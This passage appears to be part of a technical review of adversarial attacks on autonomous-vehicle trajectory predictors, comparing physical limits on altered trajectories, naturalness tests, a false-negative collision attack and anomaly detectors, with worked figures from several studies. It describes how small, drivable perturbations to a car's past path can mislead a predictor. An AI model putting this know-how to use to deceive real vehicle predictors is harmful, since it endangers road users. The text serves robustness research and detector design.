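This shows that danger doesn't require an abnormal driving policy. However, the result is only as natural as the simulated drivers, and the five driving policies that Wu and colleagues evaluated had collision rates of 0 to 4.4% on ordinary scenes. The rules for rejecting scenes also don't include the direction of travel, so only the penalty discourages a start on the wrong side of the road. The method can't replace limits on adversarial trajectories, because those attacks work by changing a vehicle's motion.

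### What five drivers were asked

Five licensed drivers judged 50 of Cao and colleagues' adversarial trajectories, which were drawn on maps showing lanes, roads and crosswalks. On average, a driver found that 2.2 (±1.3) of the 50 trajectories, or 4.4% (±2.6), broke traffic rules.

Five judges with an average of 2.2 objections made 11 objections in total. The average doesn't show how many of the 50 trajectories they objected to. It could have been as few as three if the judges objected to the same ones, or as many as 11 (22%) if they never agreed. The published description also doesn't mention any unaltered recordings among the 50. Judges might object to a few per cent of ordinary trajectories too, especially if a recorded position is slightly wrong or a line on the map is out of place.

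The drawings may also have hidden changes in speed, which attacks often use. A line on a map shows where a car went but not when, so a car that repeatedly brakes and accelerates can leave the same line as one that drives steadily. An animation would show speed better. A question about plausibility, like the one 30 drivers answered in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, would also test naturalness more directly than a question about legality.

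### Safe and legal driving

A computer can check some traffic rules, but attacks on predictors have used only a few of them. Tan and colleagues require trajectories to stay close to the original and away from obstacles. Cao and colleagues include a term for "commonsense" traffic rules, but it covers only collision avoidance. The attack averages 1/(d + 1) over the other vehicles, where d is the distance to each vehicle in metres, and multiplies the result by 0.3.

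This penalty is a weak deterrent. Suppose the attacking vehicle passes the only other car with 2 m between their centres, which leaves a 30 cm gap if both cars are 1.7 m wide. The penalty is then 0.3/3 = 0.10, compared with 0.3/11 = 0.03 at 10 m. The narrow pass therefore helps the attack if it adds more than about 7 cm to the average forecast error.

Rules about where a car may drive depend on an accurate map. Rempe and colleagues count a vehicle as off the road if more than 5% of its outline lies outside the mapped drivable area. STRIVE's attacking vehicles left the road in 10.8% of cases, but so did 10.6% of their traffic prior's ordinary forecasts in a separate test. The rule can catch gross violations, but a failure rate of about 10% is weak evidence of whether an attack is natural.

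In *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier attacks depart so far from human driving that an AV's anomaly detector can easily flag them. Their attack uses Frenet coordinates, which describe a position by its distance along a reference path and its offset to the side. A car that keeps to the middle of its lane has a constant offset even on a bend, so it is easier to separate a drift within the lane from a change in speed. According to Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, the attack also penalises curvature and its rate of change, which favours gradual steering.

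The attack succeeded in over 87% of cases on two predictors and two datasets, and it made an AV brake hard in a simulator. Dong and colleagues also report that their trajectories were much stealthier than those of earlier attacks. This is evidence that an attack doesn't need jerky steering. But smooth driving can still be abnormal. A car that brakes gently to a standstill on an open motorway may hit nothing, but other drivers would find this very strange.

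### Influence on nearby road users

Cao and colleagues propose a fourth test, based on the idea that a change in behaviour should affect how other road users plan. They adapt a measure by Boris Ivanovic and Marco Pavone, called PI, which estimates how sensitive one vehicle's plan is to another vehicle's trajectory. For an attacking vehicle with trajectory X and m other road users within 5 m, the total influence is

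S(X) = (1/m) · (PI₁ + … + PI_m)

where PI_i is the attacking vehicle's influence on road user i. The score is the difference between the altered and the original trajectory:

ΔS = S(X_altered) − S(X_original)

A score of zero means the alteration didn't change the average influence. On nuScenes, with AgentFormer as the predictor, the dataset-bounded attack scored 2.33. Cao and colleagues' own attack scored 1.34 when it fixed the vehicle's state at the start of the history window and 1.12 when it fixed the state at the end. The version that scored 1.34 also caused a larger forecast error than the dataset-bounded attack, so its lower score isn't simply the result of a weaker attack.

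The scores have no natural scale, so they support a ranking but don't show whether 1.12 is small enough to pass for normal driving. Other measures partly confirm the ranking. The area between the altered and original paths was 0.89 for the dataset-bounded attack, and 0.59 and 0.30 for the two versions of Cao and colleagues' attack, but this area measures only similarity to the original path.

The 5 m radius excludes many road users affected by abnormal driving. If the distance is measured between vehicle centres, then for cars 4.5 m long, the car behind counts only when the gap between the bumpers is less than half a metre. A car in the next lane, 3.7 m to the side, counts only if its centre is less than √(5² − 3.7²) = 3.4 m ahead or behind. The measure therefore mainly covers vehicles alongside. If a car brakes for no reason and forces a driver 15 m behind it to brake too, the score doesn't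 change.

The test can also fail in the other direction. A driver who merges into dense traffic influences everyone nearby without doing anything abnormal, while even the double swerve between lanes influences nobody on an empty road. Averaging can hide changes too, because an alteration that reduces a vehicle's influence gets a negative score, which cancels a positive one elsewhere.

### When the "wrong" forecast is right

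All four tests concern how the altered trajectory looks or how it affects others. Manoeuvre consistency separately requires that the vehicle can still complete the original manoeuvre and does complete it. The car at the stop line failed this requirement. In the left-turn example of Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, a car is about to cross the path of an oncoming AV, and the attack tries to make the AV forecast that the car will not turn. If the altered past leaves the car unable to turn, that forecast is correct and the AV has not been deceived.

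For example, suppose the road is wet, with a grip limit of 4.9 m/s², and the car enters a turn with a radius of 10 m at 6 m/s. The turn requires a lateral acceleration of 6²/10 = 3.6 m/s², which is within the limit. If an attack adds 1.3 m/s² of acceleration during the 1.1 seconds before the turn, the car ends up 0.8 m further forward, within the deviation bound of 0.9 m, and 1.4 m/s faster. The same turn now requires 7.4²/10 = 5.5 m/s², so the car will slide wide.

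The gentle acceleration breaks no rule, and drivers often speed up before an intersection. But the recorded left turn is no longer in the car's reachable set, the set of all positions it can still reach from its current state.

Two earlier attacks partly address this. Yin and colleagues use the recorded future to capture the driver's intention and to make the altered past join that future smoothly. One version of Cao and colleagues' attack goes further by fixing the final state, so the car can still drive the recorded future exactly, but this version is much weaker.

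### Altering and limiting the future as well

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues give the attack more freedom by altering the past and future trajectories together, although the predictor still receives only the past. Their control-based attack changes the accelerations and curvatures of the whole sequence. Because the vehicle model runs continuously from the first position to the last, the altered future starts exactly where the altered past ends.

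A second deviation bound of 0.9 m applies to the future trajectory. It uses the nearest-point distance, so the car may be early or late. The bound is enforced by the same logarithmic barrier as the bound on the past. If an altered past made the left turn impossible, every future the car could drive would leave the original path by more than 0.9 m, and the barrier would prevent the search from accepting that past.

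Bounding the future trajectory also constrains the past trajectory, because each future position depends on all earlier accelerations and curvatures. In the attack on ADE, the future bound reduced average acceleration in the history window from 1.66 to 0.90 m/s². It also weakened the attack, but the remaining errors are easier to interpret because the car can still make the turn.

Limiting only the path does not fully preserve the manoeuvre. Drivers in L-GAP turned either in front of the oncoming AV or behind it. Suppose one driver was recorded turning in front of the AV at a steady 3.5 m/s. An attack could slow the car by 1 m/s² during the history window and by 2 m/s² afterwards, bringing it to a standstill at the end of the 1.2-second forecast. The car would satisfy both deviation bounds and stay on its original path, but the driver would now be waiting for the AV to pass. Also limiting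 which vehicle crosses first would exclude this change.

The same example shows a problem with the error measure, because Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues compare the forecast with the recorded future, not the altered one. The stopping car would be 1.9 m behind its recorded positions on average, so even a perfect forecast of its altered future would have an ADE of 1.9 m. The actual alterations were much smaller. In the attack on ADE with both bounds, the largest deviation in the history window averaged 0.15 m, so the effect on the published results is probably modest, but comparing the forecast with the altered future would remove it.

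Altering the future also allows what Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues call a false negative collision attack. The car heads for a collision with the AV, while its altered past keeps the forecast close to the one made without an attack. In the control-based version, 72% of the altered trajectories collided with the AV's path. This version does not bound the future, because a driver who intends to crash has to abandon the original manoeuvre.

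Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues conclude that even a state-of-the-art predictor can give an AV a false sense of safety. The danger is real, because the AV has at most 1.2 seconds left to react, but the predictor may not be at fault. The largest deviation in the history window averaged only 5 to 7 cm, so the predictor received almost the same past as in the original recording and gave almost the same forecast. The collision resulted mainly from what the driver did afterwards, which an attentive human might not have foreseen either. The altered past would reveal a weakness in the predictor only if it contained some sign of the coming collision that a good driver would notice.

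## How much of the attack survives the limits

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported that their attack on single forecasts raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%, averaged over ten combinations of predictor and dataset. The sideways error averaged 2.03 m and the error along the road 3.84 m, and 62.2% of the directional errors exceeded half a lane width. The attack moved no position by more than 1 m. But the dataset-based acceleration limits allowed some paths that no car can follow, and these may account for part of the effect.

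Results varied widely around the averages. The ADE of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape rose from 1.31 m to 7.11 m, while that of GRIP++ on NGSIM rose from 7.29 m to 9.24 m, or 27%. Apolloscape had the loosest acceleration limits and NGSIM the strictest. This may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the error of Trajectron++ on NGSIM quadrupled under the same strict limits.

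### The same attack with corrected limits

Cao and colleagues reran this dataset-bounded attack on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They then ran it again with the vehicle limits from *AdvSim* in place of the dataset statistics and a direct limit on curvature. For comparison, they tested two versions of their control-based attack, one that fixes the car's state at the start of the history window and one that fixes it at the end, when the AV makes its forecast. The table gives the ADE in metres.

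| Predictor | No attack | Dataset-bounded | Dataset-bounded, corrected limits | Control-based, end fixed | Control-based, start fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

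Of these attacks, only the original dataset-bounded one broke the curvature limit.

Correcting the limits removed about nine tenths of the increase in error, or all of it in one case. The correction probably weakened many drivable paths as well as the undrivable ones, so this drop doesn't show that the attack worked almost entirely through undrivable paths. For AgentFormer with a map, only one path in ten broke the curvature limit, but the average error fell by 0.46 m. If those paths alone accounted for the drop, their error would have had to fall by 4.6 m on average. The attack shrinks its whole perturbation at once, so if the recorded path is already close to a limit at one point, little of the perturbation remains anywhere along the path.

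The control-based attack also shows that large errors don't require undrivable paths. With the start fixed, it stayed within the curvature limit and caused a much larger error than the dataset-bounded attack. Either the dataset-bounded search missed paths that would have caused larger errors, or the control-based attack did better because its limit on deviation was looser. But on average, the control-based attack's paths were closer to the originals than the dataset-bounded attack's were.

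The attack was also much weaker in the rerun than in the original experiment. For Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues reported that the attack raised ADE by 153%, from 2.69 m to 6.81 m. Cao and colleagues obtained an increase of only 35% with the same attack, but ran it for 30 optimisation steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100. Cao and colleagues also scored the best of several forecasts, as in the nuScenes prediction challenge, while Zhang and colleagues scored the most probable one. If only the best forecast counts, an attack has to spoil all of them. The scoring difference would also explain why the error without an attack was lower in the rerun.

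The version of the attack with a fixed end gives the clearest evidence that a drivable path can cause a real prediction mistake. The car can still drive the recorded future exactly, yet the ADE rises by 15% to 32%. Because the positions are half a second apart, the predictor has to infer the car's current motion partly from its earlier positions, and the attack exploits this.

### From forecast error to driving

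Cao and colleagues also weighted each error by how strongly it would influence the AV's plan. With the start fixed, their stronger attack raised this weighted ADE by 40% to 53%, compared with 70% to 85% for the ordinary ADE. Some of the added error therefore involves vehicles or moments that have little effect on the AV's plan.

An attack that stays within these limits can still disturb a planner. In the simulations described earlier, replanning every half second reduced the harm. With the rule-based planner, the AV collided in 26 of 150 scenes when it followed one six-second plan without updating it, and in 12 when it replanned. With the optimising planner, replanning reduced the number of scenes with a collision from 10 to 7, and the number in which the AV left the road from 43 to 23. Cao and colleagues give no counts for traffic without an attack, so it isn't clear how many of these failures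 the attack caused.

### Left turns recorded at 10 Hz

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues compared the attacks on Trajectron++ using 1,024 left turns from L-GAP. They forecast from a demanding moment, when the oncoming AV could only just stop before the intersection. The table shows attacks that aimed to raise ADE with the same-moment distance bounded at 0.9 m.

| Attack | ADE | Largest deviation | Mean acceleration |
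|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | – | 0.510 m/s² |
| Position-based, no physical limits | 4.045 m | 0.770 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Dataset-bounded | 3.073 m | 0.714 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Control-based | 1.030 m | 0.841 m | 1.658 m/s² |
| Control-based, future also limited | 0.250 m | 0.150 m | 0.901 m/s² |

The position-based attack added 3.93 m to the ADE. The control-based attack added 0.92 m, 23% as much, and only 0.135 m (3%) when the car also had to stay near its original path afterwards. Most of the position-based attack's effect therefore depended on physically impossible driving.

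The dataset-bounded attack was hardly more realistic than the one without physical limits. Its accelerations averaged 49 m/s², about five times gravity, so the limit must have been at least that high. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues say the difference was small mainly because the attack restricts only the resulting acceleration, not its change from the recorded value, and collisions in L-GAP loosened that restriction. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about dataset limits taken from ordinary driving.

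The result in the last row of the table depends on the vehicle model as well as the limit on the future. In the 2024 master's thesis behind the paper, Hagenus also limited the future in the two position-based attacks. The ADE hardly changed, going from 4.05 m to 4.07 m without physical limits and from 3.07 m to 2.86 m with dataset limits. These attacks can move past and future positions independently, so they can keep the future close to the original without restricting changes to the past. In the control-based attack, limiting either the past or the future also restricts the other.

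However, the 3% figure understates what is possible under the strictest limits. When Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues ran the same attack with FDE as its target, the ADE rose to 0.581 m, more than twice the result of the attack that targeted ADE directly. They explain that the error at the last position is usually the largest, so it gives the search a stronger push than an average over all positions. This push has to overcome the logarithmic barrier. At least 12% of the position-based increase is therefore achievable under the same limits, and a better search might find more.

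### Why the two studies seem to disagree

On nuScenes, the control-based attack with a fixed start caused more error than the dataset-bounded attack, but on L-GAP it caused a third as much. The main reason is probably the difference in sampling rate. A position-based attack can make a car appear faster by shifting its last two positions in opposite directions. On nuScenes, with a bound of 1 m, this adds 2 m over half a second, so the car appears 4 m/s faster. On L-GAP, with a bound of 0.9 m, it adds 1.8 m over a tenth of a second, so the car appears 18 m/s faster.

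Ignoring the deviation bound, a car that accelerates by an extra 2 m/s² throughout the window gains 2.2 m/s on L-GAP and 3 m/s on nuScenes. Removing the physical limits therefore multiplies the possible change in speed by about eight on L-GAP, which is sampled at 10 Hz, but only by about 1.3 on nuScenes, which is sampled at 2 Hz. Realistic limits could thus weaken a position-based attack far more on L-GAP than on nuScenes.

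Forecasts on nuScenes also cover five times as long, so an error in predicted speed leads to a larger position error. If the predictor overestimates a car's speed by 1 m/s, the average position error is 0.65 m on L-GAP and 3.25 m on nuScenes. Yet the percentage increase is larger on L-GAP because the error without an attack was only 0.115 m. The control-based attack made the error nine times as large there, but less than doubled it on nuScenes. The two studies' results therefore can't be compared directly in either metres or percentages.

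The dataset-bounded attack also ran for different numbers of optimisation steps, 30 in the tests by Cao and colleagues and 100 in those by Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues. Its limits on nuScenes reflected fairly ordinary driving, while those on L-GAP barely restricted it.

The studies agree more closely on what happens when the original future has to remain reachable: in both, at least half of the drivable attack's effect disappeared. On nuScenes, fixing the final state left 21% to 45% of the error that the control-based attack had added with a fixed start. On L-GAP, limiting the future left 15% of the added ADE when the attack targeted ADE, and 49% when it targeted FDE. The requirements differ because the L-GAP attack may still change the car's final position and speed.

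### A wrong forecast or a displaced car

The results on L-GAP show a trade-off between strength and plausibility. Across the twelve control-based attacks on ADE, FDE or predicted collisions, the increase in ADE was roughly equal to the largest deviation (0.84 to 1.21 times). The position-based attacks, including the dataset-bounded ones, increased ADE by between 2.6 and 5.1 cm. Limiting the future trajectory barely changed the ratio for the control-based attacks, and weakened them mainly because the search produced smaller deviations.

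An exchange rate close to one raises a doubt about what the ADE measures here. Hagenus observed that the deviation in control-based attacks builds up gradually, so it is usually largest near the end of the history window. Suppose the car is 0.84 m from its recorded position when the AV makes its forecast, and the predictor expects the car to continue parallel to its original path. The forecast may be reasonable for the car's new position, but every point would lie 0.84 m from the recorded future, which is close to the measured ADE increase of 0.92 m.

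With the future limited, the largest deviation was 0.15 m and the ADE rose by 0.135 m. That shift is small, but it could account for the whole increase. This is a rough estimate, because the shift can partly cancel or add to errors the predictor already made. Comparing the forecasts with the altered future would show how much of the increase comes from the shift. The fixed-end attack on nuScenes doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the car's final position unchanged.

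A larger error doesn't necessarily mean more danger either. Without an attack, 1.5% of the futures that Trajectron++ predicted on L-GAP collided with the AV's path. The position-based attack on ADE caused the largest average error of these attacks, more than 4 m, but the fewest predicted collisions, at 0.7%. The control-based attack with a limited future raised the share to 2.1%. That increase is modest, but no attack exceeded it, including those designed to make the AV predict a collision. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues suggest that large errors often make the predicted turn wide enough to miss the AV, while small errors leave the predicted path in its way.

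### Other predictors and attacks

How much of the attack survives also depends heavily on the predictor. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues ran the control-based attack on two predictors and two datasets, with constraints meant to preserve the original manoeuvre. With a bound of 1 m, the ADE changed as follows:

| Dataset and predictor | No attack | Control-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | 0.473 m | 2.057 m |
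| L-GAP, ADAPT | 1.169 m | 2.952 m |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | 0.116 m | 6.335 m |
| rounD, ADAPT | 0.537 m | 0.747 m |

On rounD, Trajectron++'s error grew to 55 times its original value, while ADAPT's grew by 39%. Both attacks were under the same kind of limits, so realistic limits alone don't make an attack weak. A displacement of at most 1 m can't by itself explain an error of more than 6 m. A small change in speed may contribute, since its effect grows over the forecast, but ADAPT was much less sensitive to it.

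Trajectron++ was the more accurate predictor on unaltered rounD data but by far the less robust. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared it with GRIP++. Their attack, which steers gradually and joins the recorded future trajectory smoothly, raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% on average. These increases are smaller than the 167% and 150% reported in 2022 but still substantial. The experiments cover different combinations of predictors and datasets, so the difference doesn't directly measure how much smoother driving weakens the attack.

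In a 2026 journal version of the L-GAP study, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues extended the tests to two predictors and several datasets, and again reported significant increases in prediction errors and collision rates.

Li, Yan and colleagues report that DTP-Attack, which has no explicit physical limits, raises errors to between 1.9 and 4.2 times their normal values. These factors are a poor measure of the attack's strength because they depend on the error target the team chose. A higher target would have produced higher factors and larger deviations.

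### An apparent exception: the false negative collision attack

One attack seems to escape the trade-off. In the false negative collision attack, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues have the search minimise the sum of two distances:

- the smallest distance between the car's altered future and the AV's path
- the average distance between the forecast from the altered past and the forecast from the original past

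The first term produces the collision, and the second keeps the forecast as it would have been without an attack. With the same-moment distance, the results were:

| Version | Collisions | Largest deviation in the observed past | Mean acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 73.6% | 0.423 m | 36.4 m/s² |
| Dataset-bounded | 70.9% | 0.452 m | 38.1 m/s² |
| Control-based | 72.3% | 0.074 m | 0.845 m/s² |

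The drivable version of the attack caused about as many collisions as the physically impossible ones, while changing the observed past by less than 10 cm. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues regard this as remarkably successful deception. However, the collision rate depends on the car's altered future, which the predictor never receives. The rate barely changes with how much the past is altered, which suggests that altering the past contributes little to the collisions.

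The versions also behave very differently despite their similar rates. In an example from Hagenus's thesis, the position-based version moves a single future position onto the AV's path, as if the car had jumped there and back. Only the control-based version makes the car drive continuously into the AV.

In that version, the ADE relative to the recorded future was 0.123 m, almost the same as the 0.115 m without an attack. An obvious check would be to change only the future and leave the past unaltered. If about 72% of the cars still collided, the altered past would have added nothing to the attack. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues don't report this test or how many of the recorded turns ended in a collision, although L-GAP contains several.

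A driver can change the outcome considerably after the forecast is made. An extra acceleration of 2 m/s² over the 1.2 seconds of the forecast moves the car ½ × 2 × 1.2² = 1.44 m further along its path, which may be enough to turn a near miss into a crash. In that case, almost the same past can lead to either outcome, and no single forecast can be right about both.

Trajectron++ returned 100 possible futures for each scene, and 1.8% of them included a collision with the AV. That share is too low if real drivers behave this way more often. Recordings of 16 people in a driving simulator can't establish how often a hostile driver would do so.

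The experiment also tests only one forecast, whereas an AV makes a new one at every time step. After half a second, the extra acceleration has moved the car 25 cm from where it would otherwise have been, more than three times the largest deviation in the observed past. The predictor then has much better evidence of the change, with 0.7 seconds left. If it still forecast a safe turn, the prediction would clearly have failed. If it forecast the danger but the AV could no longer stop, the planner would be at fault for relying on the most likely forecast and leaving no margin for a driver who changes course.

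## Whether plausible attacks are harder to detect

Realistic limits weaken most attacks, but a weak attack can still be dangerous if the AV doesn't recognise it. Many researchers assume that a plausible path is also hard to detect. Yin and colleagues, for example, describe the key challenge as making attacks effective "while guaranteeing their stealthiness", and rely on gradual steering and a smooth join with the future path. Few researchers have tested this assumption with a detector.

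### What a detection rate means

A detector gives each trajectory a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial trajectories that cause an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary trajectories that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that raises an alarm for every trajectory catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

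Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The false alarm rate also depends on the reference population, the ordinary traffic used for comparison. A detector that raises an alarm whenever a car brakes harder than 3 m/s² would raise few false alarms on an open motorway but many near traffic lights. The AV can therefore use a lower threshold on the motorway without raising more false alarms, which makes the same attack easier to detect there.

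A trajectory can reveal itself in three ways:

- It fails a physics check, because no real vehicle could drive it.
- It is a statistical outlier, because vehicles in the reference population rarely move that way.
- It looks odd to a person.

A trajectory can look normal to a person and still be easy for a detector to flag. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows adversarial history windows that "look very close to human eyes" to the originals, yet the paper's best detector separated one type of attack from ordinary driving with an AUC of 0.98. Conversely, a person may find it odd when a lost driver keeps slowing down to read street signs, even though the driving passes every physics check and involves no attack.

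### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting plausible attacks to be harder to detect runs as follows:

1. Detectors respond to irregular motion, such as rapid changes in acceleration.
2. The limits on an attack remove irregular motion.
3. The remaining attacks overlap with normal driving.
4. Detection therefore becomes harder.

Dong and colleagues rely on similar reasoning in *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead*.

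The argument that plausible attacks are harder to detect clearly holds for a detector that checks only physical limits. If an attack keeps acceleration below 10 m/s² and the detector raises an alarm only above 10 m/s², the detector will never catch the attack. The argument is less certain for detectors that use other information.

The idea of overlap can be made exact. Let the overlap be the share that the distributions of adversarial and ordinary trajectories have in common, from 0 if they never coincide to 1 if they are identical. Then, for every possible detector,

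detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ 1 − overlap

If the distributions are identical, no detector can do better than guessing. Conversely, a single successful detector proves that the overlap is limited.

### Attacks within the limits that still stood out

The best evidence against the second step comes from the 2022 study that introduced the limits. Zhang and colleagues found frequent changes in acceleration in both white-box and black-box attacks, even though every path stayed within the limits on deviation, speed, acceleration and jerk.

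They built two detectors to exploit the pattern. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, which used the size and direction of the acceleration. The other compared the variance of the acceleration along the trajectory with a threshold. They fitted both detectors on ordinary trajectories and randomly perturbed copies, not real attacks.

On three-second trajectories from Apolloscape, the variance threshold outperformed the SVM. It detected 88% of adversarial trajectories at a false alarm rate of 27%, and its accuracy was similar for attacks on all three predictors. By the inequality above, the overlap between the adversarial and ordinary trajectories was at most 1 − (0.88 − 0.27) = 39%.

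The limits missed this pattern because they restrict each value separately. Suppose a car alternates between speeding up and braking at 3 m/s², switching every half second. Its acceleration is below Apolloscape's longitudinal limit of 9.9 m/s², and its jerk of 6 / 0.5 = 12 m/s³ is below the limit of 16.8 m/s³. The car also stays within 0.19 m of where it would be at a steady speed. Each value is allowed, but hardly anyone drives this way for several seconds.

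The variance threshold has a similar weakness, because variance ignores the order of the values. For example, one car might hold its speed for four time steps and then brake at 3 m/s² for four, while another alternates between +1.5 and −1.5 m/s² for all eight. The variance of acceleration is 2.25 in both cases, so the threshold can't separate an ordinary stop from a suspicious wobble. Counting switches between throttle and brake would separate them, since the second car makes seven and the first makes none. Some of the 27% false alarms may therefore come from the choice of measure rather than from a true overlap with normal driving.

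### How rare attacks affect the alarms

A false alarm rate of 27% is a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose one track in 10,000 is adversarial, where a track is the AV's record of one vehicle's movement. Among 10,000 tracks, the detector produces on average

- 1 × 0.88 = 0.88 correct alarms
- 9,999 × 0.27 ≈ 2,700 false alarms

About one alarm in 3,070 is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,400 ordinary tracks.

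The figure of one in 10,000 is only an example, and the real share may be much lower. The detector can still be useful, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the AV does next. An AV that braked hard at each alarm would be more dangerous than one with no detector. If the AV instead responds mildly, such as by smoothing the suspicious track before forecasting, far more false alarms are acceptable.

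Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best AUC. For a single threshold, this means maximising the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which gives the two rates equal weight however rare attacks are. A developer who expected very few attacks would accept a lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms.

### Filters on acceleration and curvature

The argument is stronger when drivable attacks are compared with undrivable ones, because making an attack drivable makes it much harder to detect with a filter based on physical limits. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues point out that "simple filters on control states" could easily detect position-based attacks. Such a filter calculates the acceleration and curvature that a path implies and rejects impossible values, such as the average accelerations above 36 m/s² in those attacks. The control-based attack keeps both quantities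 within a permitted range, so a filter with the same range would not detect it.

A path that passes the filter can still be a statistical outlier. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues describe the trajectories in their false negative collision attack as "indistinguishable from the ground truth". They base this on forecast errors, which were similar to those for unaltered trajectories, but the average acceleration was about two thirds higher than in the originals. A detector fitted to ordinary left turns might be able to use that difference, although averages alone aren't enough to determine how well.

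They also describe a trade-off between an attack's efficiency and its "obscurity", meaning how hard it is to detect. However, they measure how noticeable an attack is by its distance from the original path, and an AV's detector never receives that path.

The filters may also be less simple in practice. Measurement noise produces large false accelerations at 10 Hz, so an AV would have to smooth the positions first, which also shrinks a zigzag. Averaging each position with its two neighbours would reduce a 10 cm zigzag to 3.3 cm. That still implies an acceleration of 13 m/s² at 10 Hz, which the filter would catch, but it would miss smaller zigzags that it could catch in noise-free data.

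Results on recorded traffic partly support this concern. Jiao and colleagues trained an SVM on the accelerations of trajectories from Argoverse 1 and 2, two datasets of city driving. Each history window had 20 positions over two seconds. Although the SVM was trained on labelled attacks, its AUC was only 0.59 to 0.75. The attack changed positions, which at this sampling rate could easily produce extreme accelerations. Measurement noise may have hidden these accelerations, or the attack may not have produced them. An SVM may also be a poor choice for this task, as it was in the 2022 tests.

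### Detectors that use the surroundings

The same change in speed may be normal before a junction and strange on an empty road, so Jiao and colleagues built detectors that use the map and the movements of nearby vehicles as well as acceleration. They trained a neural network on ordinary trajectory prediction and used it to convert each scene into 128 numbers. They then compared two ways of recognising attacks from these numbers.

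The supervised detector learns from labelled examples. A second network reduces the 128 numbers to 32, and training pulls ordinary scenes together and pushes adversarial ones away. For two ordinary scenes with representations s_i and s_j, and adversarial scenes a_1, …, a_M, the training loss is

−log [ exp(s_i·s_j/τ) / ( exp(s_i·s_j/τ) + exp(s_i·a_1/τ) + … + exp(s_i·a_M/τ) ) ]

The dot product measures similarity, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when the ordinary scenes resemble each other much more than they resemble any adversarial scene. An SVM then classifies the 32 numbers.

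The unsupervised detector needs no examples of attacks. It compresses a scene into ten numbers and tries to reconstruct the vehicle's path from them. Three of the numbers represent whether the vehicle is going straight, left or right, one represents the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and the other six have no preset meaning. Because the network has learned to reconstruct only ordinary driving, a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

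Jiao and colleagues tested attacks that maximise ADE in any direction and attacks that push the forecast sideways. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | Argoverse 1, any direction | Argoverse 1, sideways | Argoverse 2, any direction | Argoverse 2, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Supervised, with surroundings | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Unsupervised, on the path alone | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
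| Unsupervised, with surroundings | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

These results weaken the first step of the argument. Attacks that were hard to detect from their acceleration were much easier to detect from a learned representation of the whole scene. An attack can therefore stay within an acceleration limit and still differ from normal driving in other ways.

However, Jiao and colleagues tested the detectors only on attacks that caused a sideways error above 1.5 m or an ADE above 5 m, and weaker attacks are probably harder to recognise. The supervised detector also did worse on an unfamiliar attack. Its AUC on Argoverse 1 fell from 0.93 to 0.89 when they trained it on sideways attacks and tested it on attacks in any direction.

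False alarms rose more than this small drop suggests. Jiao and colleagues also report the F1 score at a detection rate of 80%, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real. (One of these scores, 0.99, must be an error, since F1 can't exceed 0.89 at that detection rate.) On Argoverse 1, the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.70, so precision fell from 82% to 62%. Detectors that did little better than guessing had a precision of about 27%, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the test trajectories were adversarial. If so, the false alarm rate rose from about 6% to 16%. If only one track in 10,000 were adversarial, about one alarm in 750 would be real for the familiar attack and one in 2,000 for the unfamiliar one. Both figures are better than in 2022, but far too low for an AV to treat each alarm as an attack.

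Fan, Wang and Li proposed another unsupervised detector in *A Novel Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Method on Adversarial Attacks for Autonomous Vehicles Trajectory Prediction* (2024). An unsupervised method suits this problem because developers can't collect examples of every future attack. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues suggest testing their control-based attack against this detector in future work. The test would be useful because the attack avoids the impossible accelerations that make many other attacks easy to detect.

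### Comparing forecasts with what happened

An AV can also detect unusual driving by comparing its earlier forecasts of another vehicle's path with what that vehicle then did. Developers already use such differences to find rare events in driving data. Smooth driving doesn't help an attacker avoid this check, because a successful attack makes the forecast wrong by definition.

The difficulty is that the AV may already have braked by the time the forecast error is obvious. In the false lane change described earlier, the forecast was on average 1.27 m too far left over three seconds. If this error grew in proportion to time, it would be only 0.36 m after half a second, 1.1 m after 1.5 seconds and 2.2 m after three.

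Predictors also make large errors in ordinary traffic, especially when a car stops or turns, so a single wrong forecast is weak evidence of an attack. Several consecutive forecasts that err in the same direction are stronger evidence, and an attack that must sustain the deception for three seconds produces this pattern. Checking for this pattern could at least help the AV stop braking sooner.

### The missing comparison

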